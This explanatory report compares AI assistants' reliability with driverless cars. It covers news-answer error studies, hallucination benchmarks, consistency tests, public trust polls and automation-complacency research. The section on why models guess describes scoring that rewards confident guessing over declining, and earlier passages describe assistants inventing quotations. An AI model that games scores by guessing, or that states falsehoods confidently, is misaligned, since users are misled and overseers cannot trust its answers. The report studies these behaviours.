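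Many of the false statements had once been true. Weeks after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named him as the current pope, and Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. In an answer about bird flu, Copilot relied on a 2006 BBC article to say that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Of the 1,053 answers that quoted someone directly, 12% had significant problems with the quotation. In an answer about a strike by Birmingham's refuse collectors, Perplexity attributed quotations to a trade union and the city council, but the BBC could not find those quotations anywhere.

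Accuracy and context depended far more on the question than on the assistant. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup had a serious fault, compared with 47% of answers about the changing death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar. The figure was 40% for "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", but there the journalists were judging how well an answer handled a disputed question, which is more subjective than counting errors. The journalists also worked for broadcasters that fear losing their audiences to AI assistants. They did not rate human-written news summaries in the same way, so the study has no human benchmark like the one for driverless cars.

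These results are also old for this field. The free version of ChatGPT then ran on GPT-4o and Gemini ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and both companies have released several generations of models since. Performance was already improving. The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, and the share of its answers with a serious fault fell from 51% to 37% in six months, even though the first test used paid versions of three of the assistants. The share with serious accuracy problems fell less, from 31% to 25%. With only 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, this smaller drop could be due to chance. So 45% is not a sound estimate of the error rate of today's assistants, but the trend is too unclear to show that false statements about the news have become rare.

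Web search lets an assistant find facts that its model never learned, but the assistant can still pick an old article, mistake a joke for fact or misread a source. Search also makes the assistant less likely to decline a question. The EBU cites NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, which found that chatbots declined to answer 31% of its questions in August 2024 and none a year later, after they had begun searching the web. NewsGuard blamed this change for a rise in false answers. In the broadcasters' own study, the assistants declined only 17 of 3,113 questions.

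### Search summaries and health answers

The broadcasters' figures do not apply to AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. AI Overviews are a separate product and answer every kind of search query, of which news is a small part. To measure their accuracy, researchers would need a separate sample of real searches and would have to count false sentences separately from true sentences with bad links.

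The usual scores for AI health answers measure how well replies meet set criteria, not how often the information is wrong. HealthBench, a test by OpenAI, has 5,000 conversations about health. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs it by having a model mark each reply against criteria that physicians wrote. Suppose two replies can each earn ten points. The first loses two because it never mentions when to see a doctor, and the second loses two because it gives the wrong dose. Both score 80%, but only the second contains a false statement, and neither score means that 20% of the reply is wrong.

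Another of the company's tests, on questions about long medical records, comes closer to measuring what a patient or insurer would want to know. An answer passes only if at least two of three AI judges find that it is complete and that nothing in it contradicts the record. An answer with nine correct findings and one invented finding therefore fails.

### How often models guess

Researchers can avoid disputes over context and tone by asking questions that have one short, definite answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this kind built at Artificial Analysis. It covers business, law, health, software, science and the humanities, and only an expert would know the answers, such as the heat content of coal coke to one decimal place. The model cannot search the web, and its instructions are to answer only if it is confident, since declining is better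 than being wrong. A second model then marks each response as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted.

The company publishes a "hallucination rate" from this test:

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The rate is a share of only the questions that the model did not get right. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts it at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best model, and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. A reader who takes these figures as shares of all answers could easily conclude that most of what these models write is false.

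On the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of questions correctly and has a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model answers about 12% of questions incorrectly. It declines or is only partly right on the other 9%. Its hallucination rate is much higher, at about 57%, because that rate counts wrong answers as a share of only the 21% of questions it did not answer correctly (12 ÷ 21).

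The same arithmetic works for three models in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026): two Gemini 4 models from Google and Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic. The counts in the table are calculated from the published scores and rounded.

| Model | Right, of 100 | Wrong, of 100 | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% |
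| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it has fewer chances to guess. Argon hardly ever gives a wrong answer, but it fully answers only about half of the questions. Which model is best depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a right one does. If the two are equal, Fable 5.2 comes first, with its net score of 67. If the harm is ten times as great, Fable 5.2 falls to 79 − 120 = −41 and Argon comes first with 48 − 20 = 28.

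These rates change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had dropped from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. On the current version of the test, it then rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The rate can also vary with a model's settings. For example, Gemini 4 Carbon's is 11% when it reasons at length and 4% at medium effort.

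Models have improved on the test over the longer term. When Jackson and colleagues introduced it in November 2025, GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it was wrong on about 49% of all questions. Only three of the 36 models they tested gave more right answers than wrong ones. A year later, the company has removed the questions that had become too easy, and Fable 5.2 gives more than six right answers for each wrong one on the revised test.

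These results don't measure the error rate for everyday questions, because the company chose the questions because they were hard for models and took away the web search that many assistants would use. The test is much better for comparing how models behave when they lack a fact.

### Why models guess instead of declining

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the way companies train and score models rewards guessing. They asked one model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

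The argument begins with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a huge amount of text. A person's name doesn't predict their birthday, so the model can give the right date only if the text contained it and the model retained it. A method from the mathematician Alan Turing provides an estimate of how many such facts are missing. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species seen only once. Turing's method puts the chance that the next bird will be of a new species at about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage.

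Birthdays are a special case of a more general result. Imagine giving the model a mixture of statements, half of them true and half of them random plausible falsehoods, and using the probabilities it assigns to sort them. Kalai and colleagues prove that, roughly,

rate of errors when writing ≥ 2 × rate of errors when sorting.

For spelling, sorting is easy, so the bound is close to zero, and models rarely misspell words in practice. For the birthdays of people who never appeared in the text, sorting fails half the time, so the bound approaches 100%. That makes sense because only one of 365 possible dates is right for each person.

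The proof does not show that false answers are inevitable. It assumes that the model's probabilities roughly match the patterns in its training text. The first stage of training aims for this match, but later training can change it. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never state a falsehood, though it wouldn't be much use.

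Kalai and colleagues argue that the problem survives later training because of how tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 out of 100 questions and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The model that answers "I don't know" to the other 30 scores 70, while the model that guesses ranks higher with an average score of 76, despite giving 24 wrong answers on average. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who tune a model to do well on such tests will therefore tend to produce one that guesses.

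They propose telling the model how confident it must be before answering, and setting the penalty to match. If the required confidence is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points. A model whose chance of being right is p then expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 80% sure should answer, since it expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. A model that is 70% sure expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points and should decline.

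Artificial Analysis's net score takes off one point for a wrong answer, so a model trying to maximise its score would guess whenever it was more than 50% likely to be right. That threshold is reasonable for trivia but far too risky for medicine. In the company's overall ranking of models, the share of right answers on this test counts for 10% and avoiding wrong guesses for another 5% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Giving weight to avoiding wrong guesses is a small step towards the change that Kalai and colleagues want.

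The published rates fit the argument about scoring fairly well. Leading models differ widely in how often they guess, and OpenAI nearly halved the rate from one model to the next without losing accuracy, so guessing can't simply be a fixed property of the technology. But the rates don't show why the models differ. Companies could have changed the scoring, the training examples or something else. The argument about scoring is still plausible, but nobody has tested it by training two models that differ only in how they were scored.

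### Right once and right every time

A model that is almost always right may still make occasional mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests for these with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, and those in each group test the same skill with small changes, such as different names or a different layout.

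The five best of the 18 models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would get all four versions in a group right on four tries each, or 16 out of 16. The same five models averaged 86% of groups, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. All five could solve at least one version in every group, so they seldom lacked the skill completely.

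The drop from about 97% to 86% is smaller than it would be if errors were random. If each answer had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, a model would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time. Instead, errors cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on every try, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. Asking a question again will therefore expose some errors, but in many cases the assistant will be wrong again.

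Trying a similar question is not much of a check either. In most of the groups where one of the 12 best models made any mistake, it got only one of the four versions wrong and answered the other three correctly every time. An assistant that correctly counts the mugs in three pictures may still miscount them in a fourth.

A user who judges an assistant by its typical answers can easily miss its errors. If an assistant is right 97% of the time, a user who carefully checks 20 answers has a 54% chance of finding no errors, but an office that puts 1,000 documents through it should expect about 30 mistakes. Kalra and Paddock's formula for miles driven without a death also applies to answers. By that formula, a user who finds 20 right answers in a row can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 14%. To be equally confident that it is below 1%, the user would have to check 299 answers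 and find every one right, which hardly anyone does.

The mistakes can also be hard to spot. Of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined, 40% were off by one or had a single wrong element. In about another 8%, the model answered a familiar version of the question, for instance by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed. Such an answer looks right to anyone who skims the question.

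The 3% error rate is probably too high for simple questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. Many of the errors also came from pictures, with 73% of the wrong answers involving a misread image. The nine best models answered every question correctly in 83% to 97% of the question groups without pictures, compared with 64% to 89% of those with pictures. People who use an assistant only for text will probably get more consistent answers than the headline figures indicate.

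### How people do on the same questions

*Humanity's First Exam* also offers one of the few direct comparisons between AI models and people. Four people answered the original question in each group, with pen and paper but no calculator or web search, and got 90.8% right. Twelve of the 18 models did better than that on a single try across the full set. If anything, the 90.8% overstates human accuracy, because Kelly and colleagues had discarded every question that fewer than three of the four people solved. People got 80.3% right before those questions were removed.

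It would therefore be unfair to compare the models' 86% with a person who never makes mistakes. Each person answered each question only once, so nobody knows how often people would have got 16 out of 16 right. If their errors were independent, someone who is right 90.8% of the time would do so about 21% of the time. Human errors probably cluster too, so the true figure may well be higher, but there is no reason to assume it would be near 100%.

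The more important difference may be in which questions people and models get wrong. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models did badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. Questions that all four people solved were no easier for the models than questions that one of the four got wrong. It is reasonable to assume that a person who can solve a hard logic problem can also count the keys on a ring. That assumption fails for AI models, so someone who checks only their answers to questions that look difficult will miss errors.

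## What do people believe about AI's reliability, and how far off are they?

Most Americans believe driverless cars are more dangerous than cars with human drivers. In May 2026, YouGov asked 1,112 US adult citizens which is currently safer to ride in (*Driverless Cars*, 2026). 65% chose a car driven by an average person and 7% chose a driverless car, while the rest saw no difference or weren't sure. Waymo's injury-crash rate is 82% below the human benchmark, so the 7% are right about its taxis. Opinions about AI assistants are more divided. Most people who ask them health questions trust them on health, while most who don't ask distrust them.

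Pollsters seldom ask people to estimate a number, such as how many of 100 AI answers would be wrong. So their results can show that people overestimate or underestimate AI's reliability, but not by how much.

### Beliefs about driverless cars

When YouGov changed the alternative to "a car driven by you", 72% thought it safer than a driverless car, and 8% thought the driverless car safer. Asked which is safer to encounter as a pedestrian at a crosswalk, 61% chose the average driver and 11% the driverless car. But when asked which would be safer to ride in 50 years from now, 34% chose the human driver and 30% the driverless car. Many people who distrust today's driverless cars therefore don't think that machines will always drive worse than people.

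The 72% are probably not all safer drivers than a Waymo, whose injury-crash rate is about 18% of the average human driver's. If 72% of drivers did that well and everyone drove the same distance, the other 28% would have to crash more than three times as often as the average driver. That is possible, since bad drivers have more than their share of crashes. But the human benchmark also counts crashes that somebody else caused, which even excellent drivers sometimes have.

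Opinion has not followed the evidence over time either. James's *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest* reports on an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 58% said American roads would be safest with all or mostly human-driven cars, and 19% said all or mostly driverless ones. In 2018 the figures were 47% and 28%. Belief in the safety of driverless cars fell between the two polls, while driverless taxis were building up nearly all of their safety record. Opinion may have warmed since then. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025) found that 25% of Americans were enthusiastic about driverless cars in September 2025, and the share rose to 32% the following May. That rise is slightly larger than chance would usually produce, though people can be enthusiastic for reasons other than safety.

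Many pollsters ask people how comfortable they would feel riding in a driverless car. *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) describes a February survey of 5,119 adults by the Pew Research Center, a polling and research organisation. It found that 71% would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable, while 7% would be extremely or very comfortable, or 23% if people who would be "somewhat comfortable" are included. *America meets the self-driving car* (Batur and Pendyala) reports nearly the same result from the Transportation Heartbeat of America, an academic survey of 8,567 adults. In that survey, 24.7% would feel comfortable riding alone, a figure that also includes those who would be "somewhat comfortable".

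Unease about driverless cars extends beyond the United States. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analysed surveys from 29 countries in which people rated their comfort from 0 to 10. On average, 57% gave a driverless car a rating of 3 or lower. Japanese and South Korean respondents were more comfortable than most. But differences between countries accounted for only about 5 to 7% of the variation in attitudes, so most of the variation was among people in the same country. Some of the interviews date from late 2022, before many people had heard of robotaxis. In YouGov's November 2026 comparison, *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars.

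### Is the distrust a mistake?

People can feel uncomfortable in a self-driving car without believing it is likely to crash. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* reports that most Londoners feel uncomfortable with the cars but tend to think they will one day be as safe as human-driven ones. Londoners don't object to automation in general. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology* reports that most would be comfortable on self-driving trains, especially with a staff member on board.

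Some objections to driverless cars have nothing to do with crashes. Jervis (2026) reports in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* that Britons' biggest fear about them is job losses. In the American poll from May, 59% named job losses as a disadvantage of driverless taxis, the same share as named technical malfunctions. In another YouGov poll, 78% of Americans said they would pick a taxi with a human driver if price and convenience were the same, as did 85% of Britons in a matching YouGov poll. People who choose a human driver to protect that driver's job, or to get help with their luggage, are not misjudging how reliable the cars are.

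These defences don't apply to the 65% who think an average driver is safer, because they stated a belief about risk. They may still have had a different car in mind. "A driverless car" could mean a Waymo in Phoenix, a Cruise taxi (which crashed more often than human ride-hail drivers) or any future car on a snowy motorway, where there is hardly any evidence. Some people probably think of a Tesla with driver assistance switched on. They had less reason to call the car safer, because there is no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. In Gallup's October 2025 poll, 10% of Americans said they had ridden in a driverless car, but later polls put the figure at 5% (Pew), 7% (the Heartbeat survey) and 4% (YouGov). The share of people who have ever ridden in one can't have halved within months while the services were expanding. Differences between the samples may explain part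 of the gap, but a loose reading of "driverless" is a likely cause too.

This defence is only partly convincing, because YouGov asked which car is *currently* safer to ride in, and the driverless car an American is most likely to be offered a ride in is a Waymo. Judging by the evidence about injuries, most of the 65% are probably wrong. Many of them may not know the record, and 40% could not say whether driverless taxis operate in their state. But someone who doesn't know the record should answer "not sure", and only 15% did.

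People's predictions are much harder to call wrong. When YouGov asked what would happen to the number of people killed or injured in traffic if driverless cars became widespread, 34% thought an increase was likely, 21% thought a decrease was likely, and 29% were unsure. The answer depends on companies that have published no crash rates and on roads and weather that Waymo's figures don't cover. Even for Waymo, the evidence about deaths is only suggestive. A decrease seems more likely than an increase, but an informed person could reasonably be unsure. It is also reasonable that 29% of Americans in the taxi poll would feel comfortable in a driverless taxi only in good weather, since so little of the published mileage includes snow.

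### Beliefs about AI assistants

Few people say they trust AI chatbots for news. The 2026 Digital News Report, an annual survey by the Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford, covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Its chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* reports that 20% trust news from AI chatbots, compared with 37% who trust most news most of the time. In Britain, only 6% trust answers from chatbots, according to Press Gazette.

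This 20% is a share of people, not their estimate of how many answers are right, so comparing it with an accuracy rate can't show that people badly underrate the assistants. Someone who thinks an assistant gets four out of five news answers right may well say they don't trust it. That estimate would roughly match what the European broadcasters found in 2025, when 20% of answers had a significant accuracy problem. It is reasonable not to trust such a source. Today's assistants may deserve more trust, but nobody has repeated the broadcasters' test on them.

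Trust in AI is higher for health information. KFF (2026), an American health-policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March and found that 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. Of those who had asked AI about physical health, 69% trusted AI tools "a great deal" or "a fair amount" to give reliable health information.

Answers to other questions suggest a more moderate view. In a Pew survey reported by Healthcare Dive, only 18% rated chatbots' health information extremely or very accurate, while nearly half found the tools very convenient. Fierce Healthcare's *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information* puts the same accuracy rating at 65% for doctors and other healthcare providers and 7% for social media. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports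 that 47% of users called the information extremely or very helpful and 48% called it somewhat helpful. The typical user seems to believe that a chatbot is handy and often right, but less accurate than a doctor. No published error rate for everyday health questions is good enough to show whether that belief overestimates chatbots' accuracy.

People's trust in AI also varies by topic. In a 2024 KFF survey, 54% of respondents trusted chatbots to give reliable information about practical tasks such as cooking, 48% about technology, 29% about health and 19% about politics. This is some of the functional specificity that Lee and See wanted. The differences may also reflect the stakes, since a bad recipe does less harm than a bad diagnosis.

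People's confidence that they can catch errors is more worrying. In May 2026, 56% of adults told KFF (2026) they were confident they could tell true health information from false when it came from an AI chatbot. Confidence was higher among people who used AI for health at least monthly (69%) than among everyone else (51%). KFF did not test whether they could. Regular users may have learned to spot mistakes, or they may have noticed few because they rarely checked. The second explanation is worth taking seriously because Kelly and colleagues found that many wrong answers differ from the right one in a single detail.

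### People who have tried it

In both fields, people who have used the technology trust it far more than people who haven't.

| Question | Have used it | Have not | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely or very comfortable riding in a driverless car | 40% | 5% | Bishop |
| Somewhat or very comfortable riding alone in one | 72% | 21% | Batur and Pendyala |
| Trust news from AI chatbots | 44% | 17% | Reuters Institute |
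| Trust AI for health information | 69% | 18% | KFF |

People choose whether to ride in a driverless car, so greater trust among riders doesn't show that riding reduces distrust. In the Heartbeat survey, 18.1% of people with graduate degrees had ridden in one, compared with 3.1% of those with some college education or an associate degree. The highest-income households were nearly four times as likely to have ridden as the lowest-income ones, and men were more than twice as likely as women. The groups that were more likely to have ridden were also more comfortable with the cars.

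Self-selection alone could produce the whole gap in comfort between people who had ridden and people who hadn't. Of every 100 people in the survey, about 7 had ridden, and 5 of those 7 were comfortable riding alone. About 20 of the other 93 were comfortable too. So about 20% of comfortable people had ridden, compared with under 3% of uncomfortable people. If comfortable people were about eight times as likely to try a ride and the ride changed nobody's mind, the survey would produce the same results. The gap probably has both causes, because some nervous first-time passengers surely relax. To find out how many, researchers would have to question the same people before and after a ride, and preferably pick at random who got one.

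Anyone who has ever ridden in a self-driving car counts as a rider, even if they hated it. For AI assistants, the Reuters Institute counts only people who used a chatbot for news in the past week as users, and KFF counts only those who used AI for health in the past year. People who give up after a string of bad answers therefore soon count as non-users, which raises average trust among the remaining users even if none of them has changed their mind.

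Even when a ride changes someone's mind, it gives them little evidence about safety. Human drivers in Waymo's cities go about 265,000 miles between injury crashes, so a few uneventful miles can't show that a driverless car is safer than a human driver. The passenger's belief may become more accurate, but an uneventful ride with a much less safe fleet would have reassured them just as much.

Three in four Americans want to be able to take control manually if something goes wrong. Batur and Pendyala found this wish just as common among people who had ridden in a self-driving car as among those who hadn't, so people can evidently trust a car and still want a way to stop it.

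### Low trust, high use

Americans seem to use AI heavily while thinking poorly of it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of adults use chatbots, 42% use them to search for information, and 60% read the AI summaries above search results. Yet 40% expect AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, while 16% expect a positive one.

Part of this contrast comes from asking about "AI" in general. When Pew asked what type of AI first came to mind, 29% said chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction, and fewer than 0.5% driverless cars. We can therefore learn almost nothing about people's views of cars from their responses to a general question. Those responses can also combine worries about jobs or privacy with doubts about whether AI's answers are correct. Bautista and colleagues found that Americans were more uneasy than the international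 average about driverless cars but close to it on surgery by robots, a difference that a single score for trust in AI would hide.

Much of the remaining gap between use and trust disappears once users and non-users are separated, because most of the distrust is among non-users. KFF's figures imply that about 9% of American adults had asked AI about their physical health without at least a fair amount of trust in it (31% of the 29% who had asked). For news, the Reuters Institute's figures imply that about 6% of people use chatbots every week without saying that they trust them. Both groups are much smaller than a comparison of total use with average trust would suggest. People who read a summary they didn't ask for at the top of a search page also aren't necessarily relying on it.

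About half of the people who use chatbots for news seldom open the original source, by their own account. The Reuters Institute found that 4% of everyone it surveyed across 27 markets say they always or often click through from a chatbot to the source, compared with 19% from search engines. Only 9% of respondents used chatbots for news at all, so about 44% of those users say they click through always or often, though rounding in the published figures means the share could be anywhere from 37% to 53%. Some of them will have remembered clicking through more often than they did.

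Of people who had asked AI about a physical health problem, 58% told KFF that they later followed up with a doctor or other provider, compared with 42% of those who had asked about mental health. Young adults were the least likely to follow up. Of adults aged 18 to 29, 36% had asked AI about physical health and 21% had asked but not followed up, so nearly six in ten of those who asked did not consult a provider.

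Not all of these users trusted the AI too much, since many health questions don't need a doctor and some people can't see one. Among users under 30, 38% said a major reason for turning to AI was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment, and 29% said they couldn't afford one. Without AI, these people might have had no advice at all.

Interviews give a better idea of how users think. *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, describes research at Northwestern University in which all 20 participants preferred AI to going directly to a news publisher. They knew the answers were imperfect and thought the convenience was worth it for most purposes, but still turned to established outlets for high-stakes stories. A separate study of 53 people had similar findings. Both samples are too small to represent the public, but the reasoning is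 sound, because an answer is worth checking only when the expected loss from an error outweighs the effort of checking.

Participants in the same interviews also made a definite mistake. They checked an answer's citations for names such as CNN or the *New York Times* and took these as a sign that the answer was reliable, often without opening the links. Some said they could trust what the AI told them because they trusted CNN. That follows only if the AI reported CNN correctly, and the broadcasters found serious sourcing faults in 31% of answers.

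## Why do people who supervise automation stop watching it?

People who supervise automation tend to stop watching it because it usually works and looking away almost never has consequences for them. Psychologists call this automation complacency. They first measured it in simulated cockpits, and other researchers have since filmed it in cars. But many drivers keep watching, and some of those who crash are looking at the hazard when they hit it.

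### Missed failures in simulated cockpits

The first experimental evidence came from Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people spent four half-hour sessions on a computer flight simulation. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the participants had to catch those themselves. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For the others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes.

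After about 20 minutes, the people with the unchanging routine were catching about a third of its failures, while the people whose routine kept changing were catching about four fifths. When monitoring was their only task, participants caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was.

The first group included people whose automated routine was constantly poor, so a machine doesn't have to be very good for people to stop checking it. Predictable behaviour may be enough. People monitored the machine well when they had no other work, but fell behind when other tasks competed for their attention. That makes it hard to call their behaviour a mistake, because someone with three jobs has to neglect one of them, and the obvious choice is the one a machine is already doing. Whether they neglected it too much depends on how harmful a missed malfunction is compared with poor flying,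 and neither causes harm in a simulation.

People can also make mistakes by following a machine's advice. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes a 1999 experiment in which Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick put 80 students in a basic flight simulator and gave half of them an automated aid. The aid was usually right, but sometimes it failed to announce an event that the instruments showed, and a student who therefore missed the event made an error of omission. The aid also sometimes recommended an action that the instruments contradicted, and following that advice was an error of commission.

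When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the instruments. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time. These effects are large, but they come only from the events on which the aid failed. Deciding whether the aid is worth having would also require counting the events it helped people catch. The students also had much less practice reading instruments than pilots have.

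Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed studies of complacency and automation bias, which researchers had mostly treated separately. Complacency is a failure to monitor the automation, and it appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. They found it in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it. Automation bias occurs when a person gives the machine's recommendation, or the absence of an alert, more weight than the other evidence justifies. It can produce errors of omission and commission. A driver who reads a phone while the car drifts is complacent. It is closer to automation bias when a driver sees an obstacle but assumes the car will steer around it, and a warning to look at the road would not help in that case.

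### The robot in the smoke

In the laboratory, people have overtrusted a robot even after seeing it fail. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues had a robot lead each of the 26 participants in the main experiment to a meeting room, guiding half of them badly on the way. The researchers then staged a fire, with smoke in the hallway and an alarm. The robot, now lit up and waving participants on, directed them to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked one they had come in by. All 26 followed it, including the 13 who had seen it fail a few minutes earlier.

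The researchers then tried to find out what it would take to stop people following the robot. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the robot stopped moving for several participants, and an experimenter told them it had broken down. With others it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, and some people still followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Robinette told R&D World that, of the 42 participants across all the tests, 37 followed the robot, two waited and three left by the marked exit. So 11 of the 16 people in these harsher tests still followed its directions.

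The participants may have had reasons other than blind faith in machines to follow the robot. The smoke was in the hallway that led to the marked exit, so the robot was pointing away from the apparent fire. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" might also have been programmed with a route to a back exit, even if it was bad at finding meeting rooms. The participants also knew they were in a university experiment, where nobody was likely to let a robot lead them into real danger. Some of them may have trusted the experimenters, or done what they thought was expected of them.

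One of the researchers later acknowledged in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) that a convincing sham emergency is hard to create when people know they are in a study. The paper also describes an online version in which participants were much less obedient. When the robot had made no mistakes and offered to lead them to an exit, 75% followed it. That fell to 60% if the robot had made a mistake earlier, 45% if a crowd was running the other way, and under 12% if both happened. In a version where one robot pointed people on to the next, 27% followed the directions even under the best conditions.

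In the online study, people did trust the robot less after its mistake, but what other people were doing influenced them even more. The participants in the smoke had no crowd to follow. Wagner also cites another group's experiment with a physical robot, which only about 12% of evacuees followed. None of these studies is an exact replication, and remote participants risk nothing by ignoring a robot on a screen. Still, the results give little support to the idea that people in an emergency will generally follow any robot anywhere.

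Holbrook, Holman and colleagues designed the experiment in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* to rule out the possibility that people follow a robot only because they think the experiment requires it. Participants walk through a virtual campus with a robot that tells them they may go anywhere and use any exit. The robot makes two navigation errors and then, after a gunman begins an attack, gives a series of bad recommendations. In a comparison group, it announces that it is powering down, which lets the researchers see what people do without its advice. The researchers report that participants behave much like those in the earlier physical experiments, but their short paper describes the design and gives no counts.

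### How attention slips away

Unlike people in the robot experiments, who faced a sudden choice with little information, people supervising a car have plenty of information and rarely have a choice to make.

The process starts because failures are rare. Suppose a car's assistance system makes a dangerous mistake once every 100 hours. A driver who looks at a phone for five seconds has about a 1 in 72,000 chance of looking away at the moment it happens. The driver reads the message every time and almost never comes to harm. After a few hundred such glances, the driver has what feels like good evidence that glancing away is safe. That evidence is good for ordinary driving but nearly worthless for judging whether it is safe to look away when the system makes a mistake.

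People who supervise automated driving badly also get no signal that they are doing so, because the car drives just as smoothly whether or not anyone is watching. When people drive badly by hand, they find out quickly because the car wanders or another driver honks.

*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* describes how minds wander when driving is monotonous, so drivers can lose track of the road without intending to. Others fill the time with their phones or the car's entertainment system. When something goes wrong, all of these drivers have to work out what the traffic and the car are doing before they can decide how to act. At 70 miles per hour, a car covers about 31 metres every second, so a driver who needs three seconds to understand the situation travels nearly 100 metres before touching the brake.

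*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) cites a meta-analysis of 18 studies in fields including aviation and process control. It found that more automation improved routine performance but left operators less aware of the situation and worse at recovering when something failed. Engineers call it an irony of automation that a better machine leaves its supervisor less able to take over.

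Greater reliability can therefore make each remaining failure more dangerous, and sometimes even raise the total number of crashes. If a crash happens whenever the driver fails to correct a dangerous mistake, then

crashes per mile = dangerous mistakes per mile × share the driver misses.

The table applies this to three imaginary systems.

| Dangerous mistake every | Share the driver misses | Crash every |
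|---|---|---|
| 100 miles | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 miles |
| 5,000 miles | 1 in 10 | 50,000 miles |
| 1,000,000 miles | 1 in 2 | 2,000,000 miles |

The second system makes mistakes 50 times less often than the first, but each mistake is 100 times as likely to end in a crash, so crashes are twice as frequent. The third system is by far the safest, even though its driver is the least attentive. Better automation under a human supervisor is therefore more dangerous only if the driver's attention falls faster than the car's mistakes do. That seems most likely with systems of middling reliability, which work well enough for drivers to relax but still need supervision.

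### Drivers who see the hazard and hit it

Victor and colleagues tested whether it is enough for drivers to keep their eyes on the road, using a Swedish test track and 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on automated driving. Each spent half an hour following another car at up to 70 kilometres per hour in an SUV that steered and kept its distance with high reliability. Then the car ahead swerved around an object in the lane, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag. The drivers could have glimpsed the object earlier on a curve, but the car ahead then hid it until about three seconds before they reached it.

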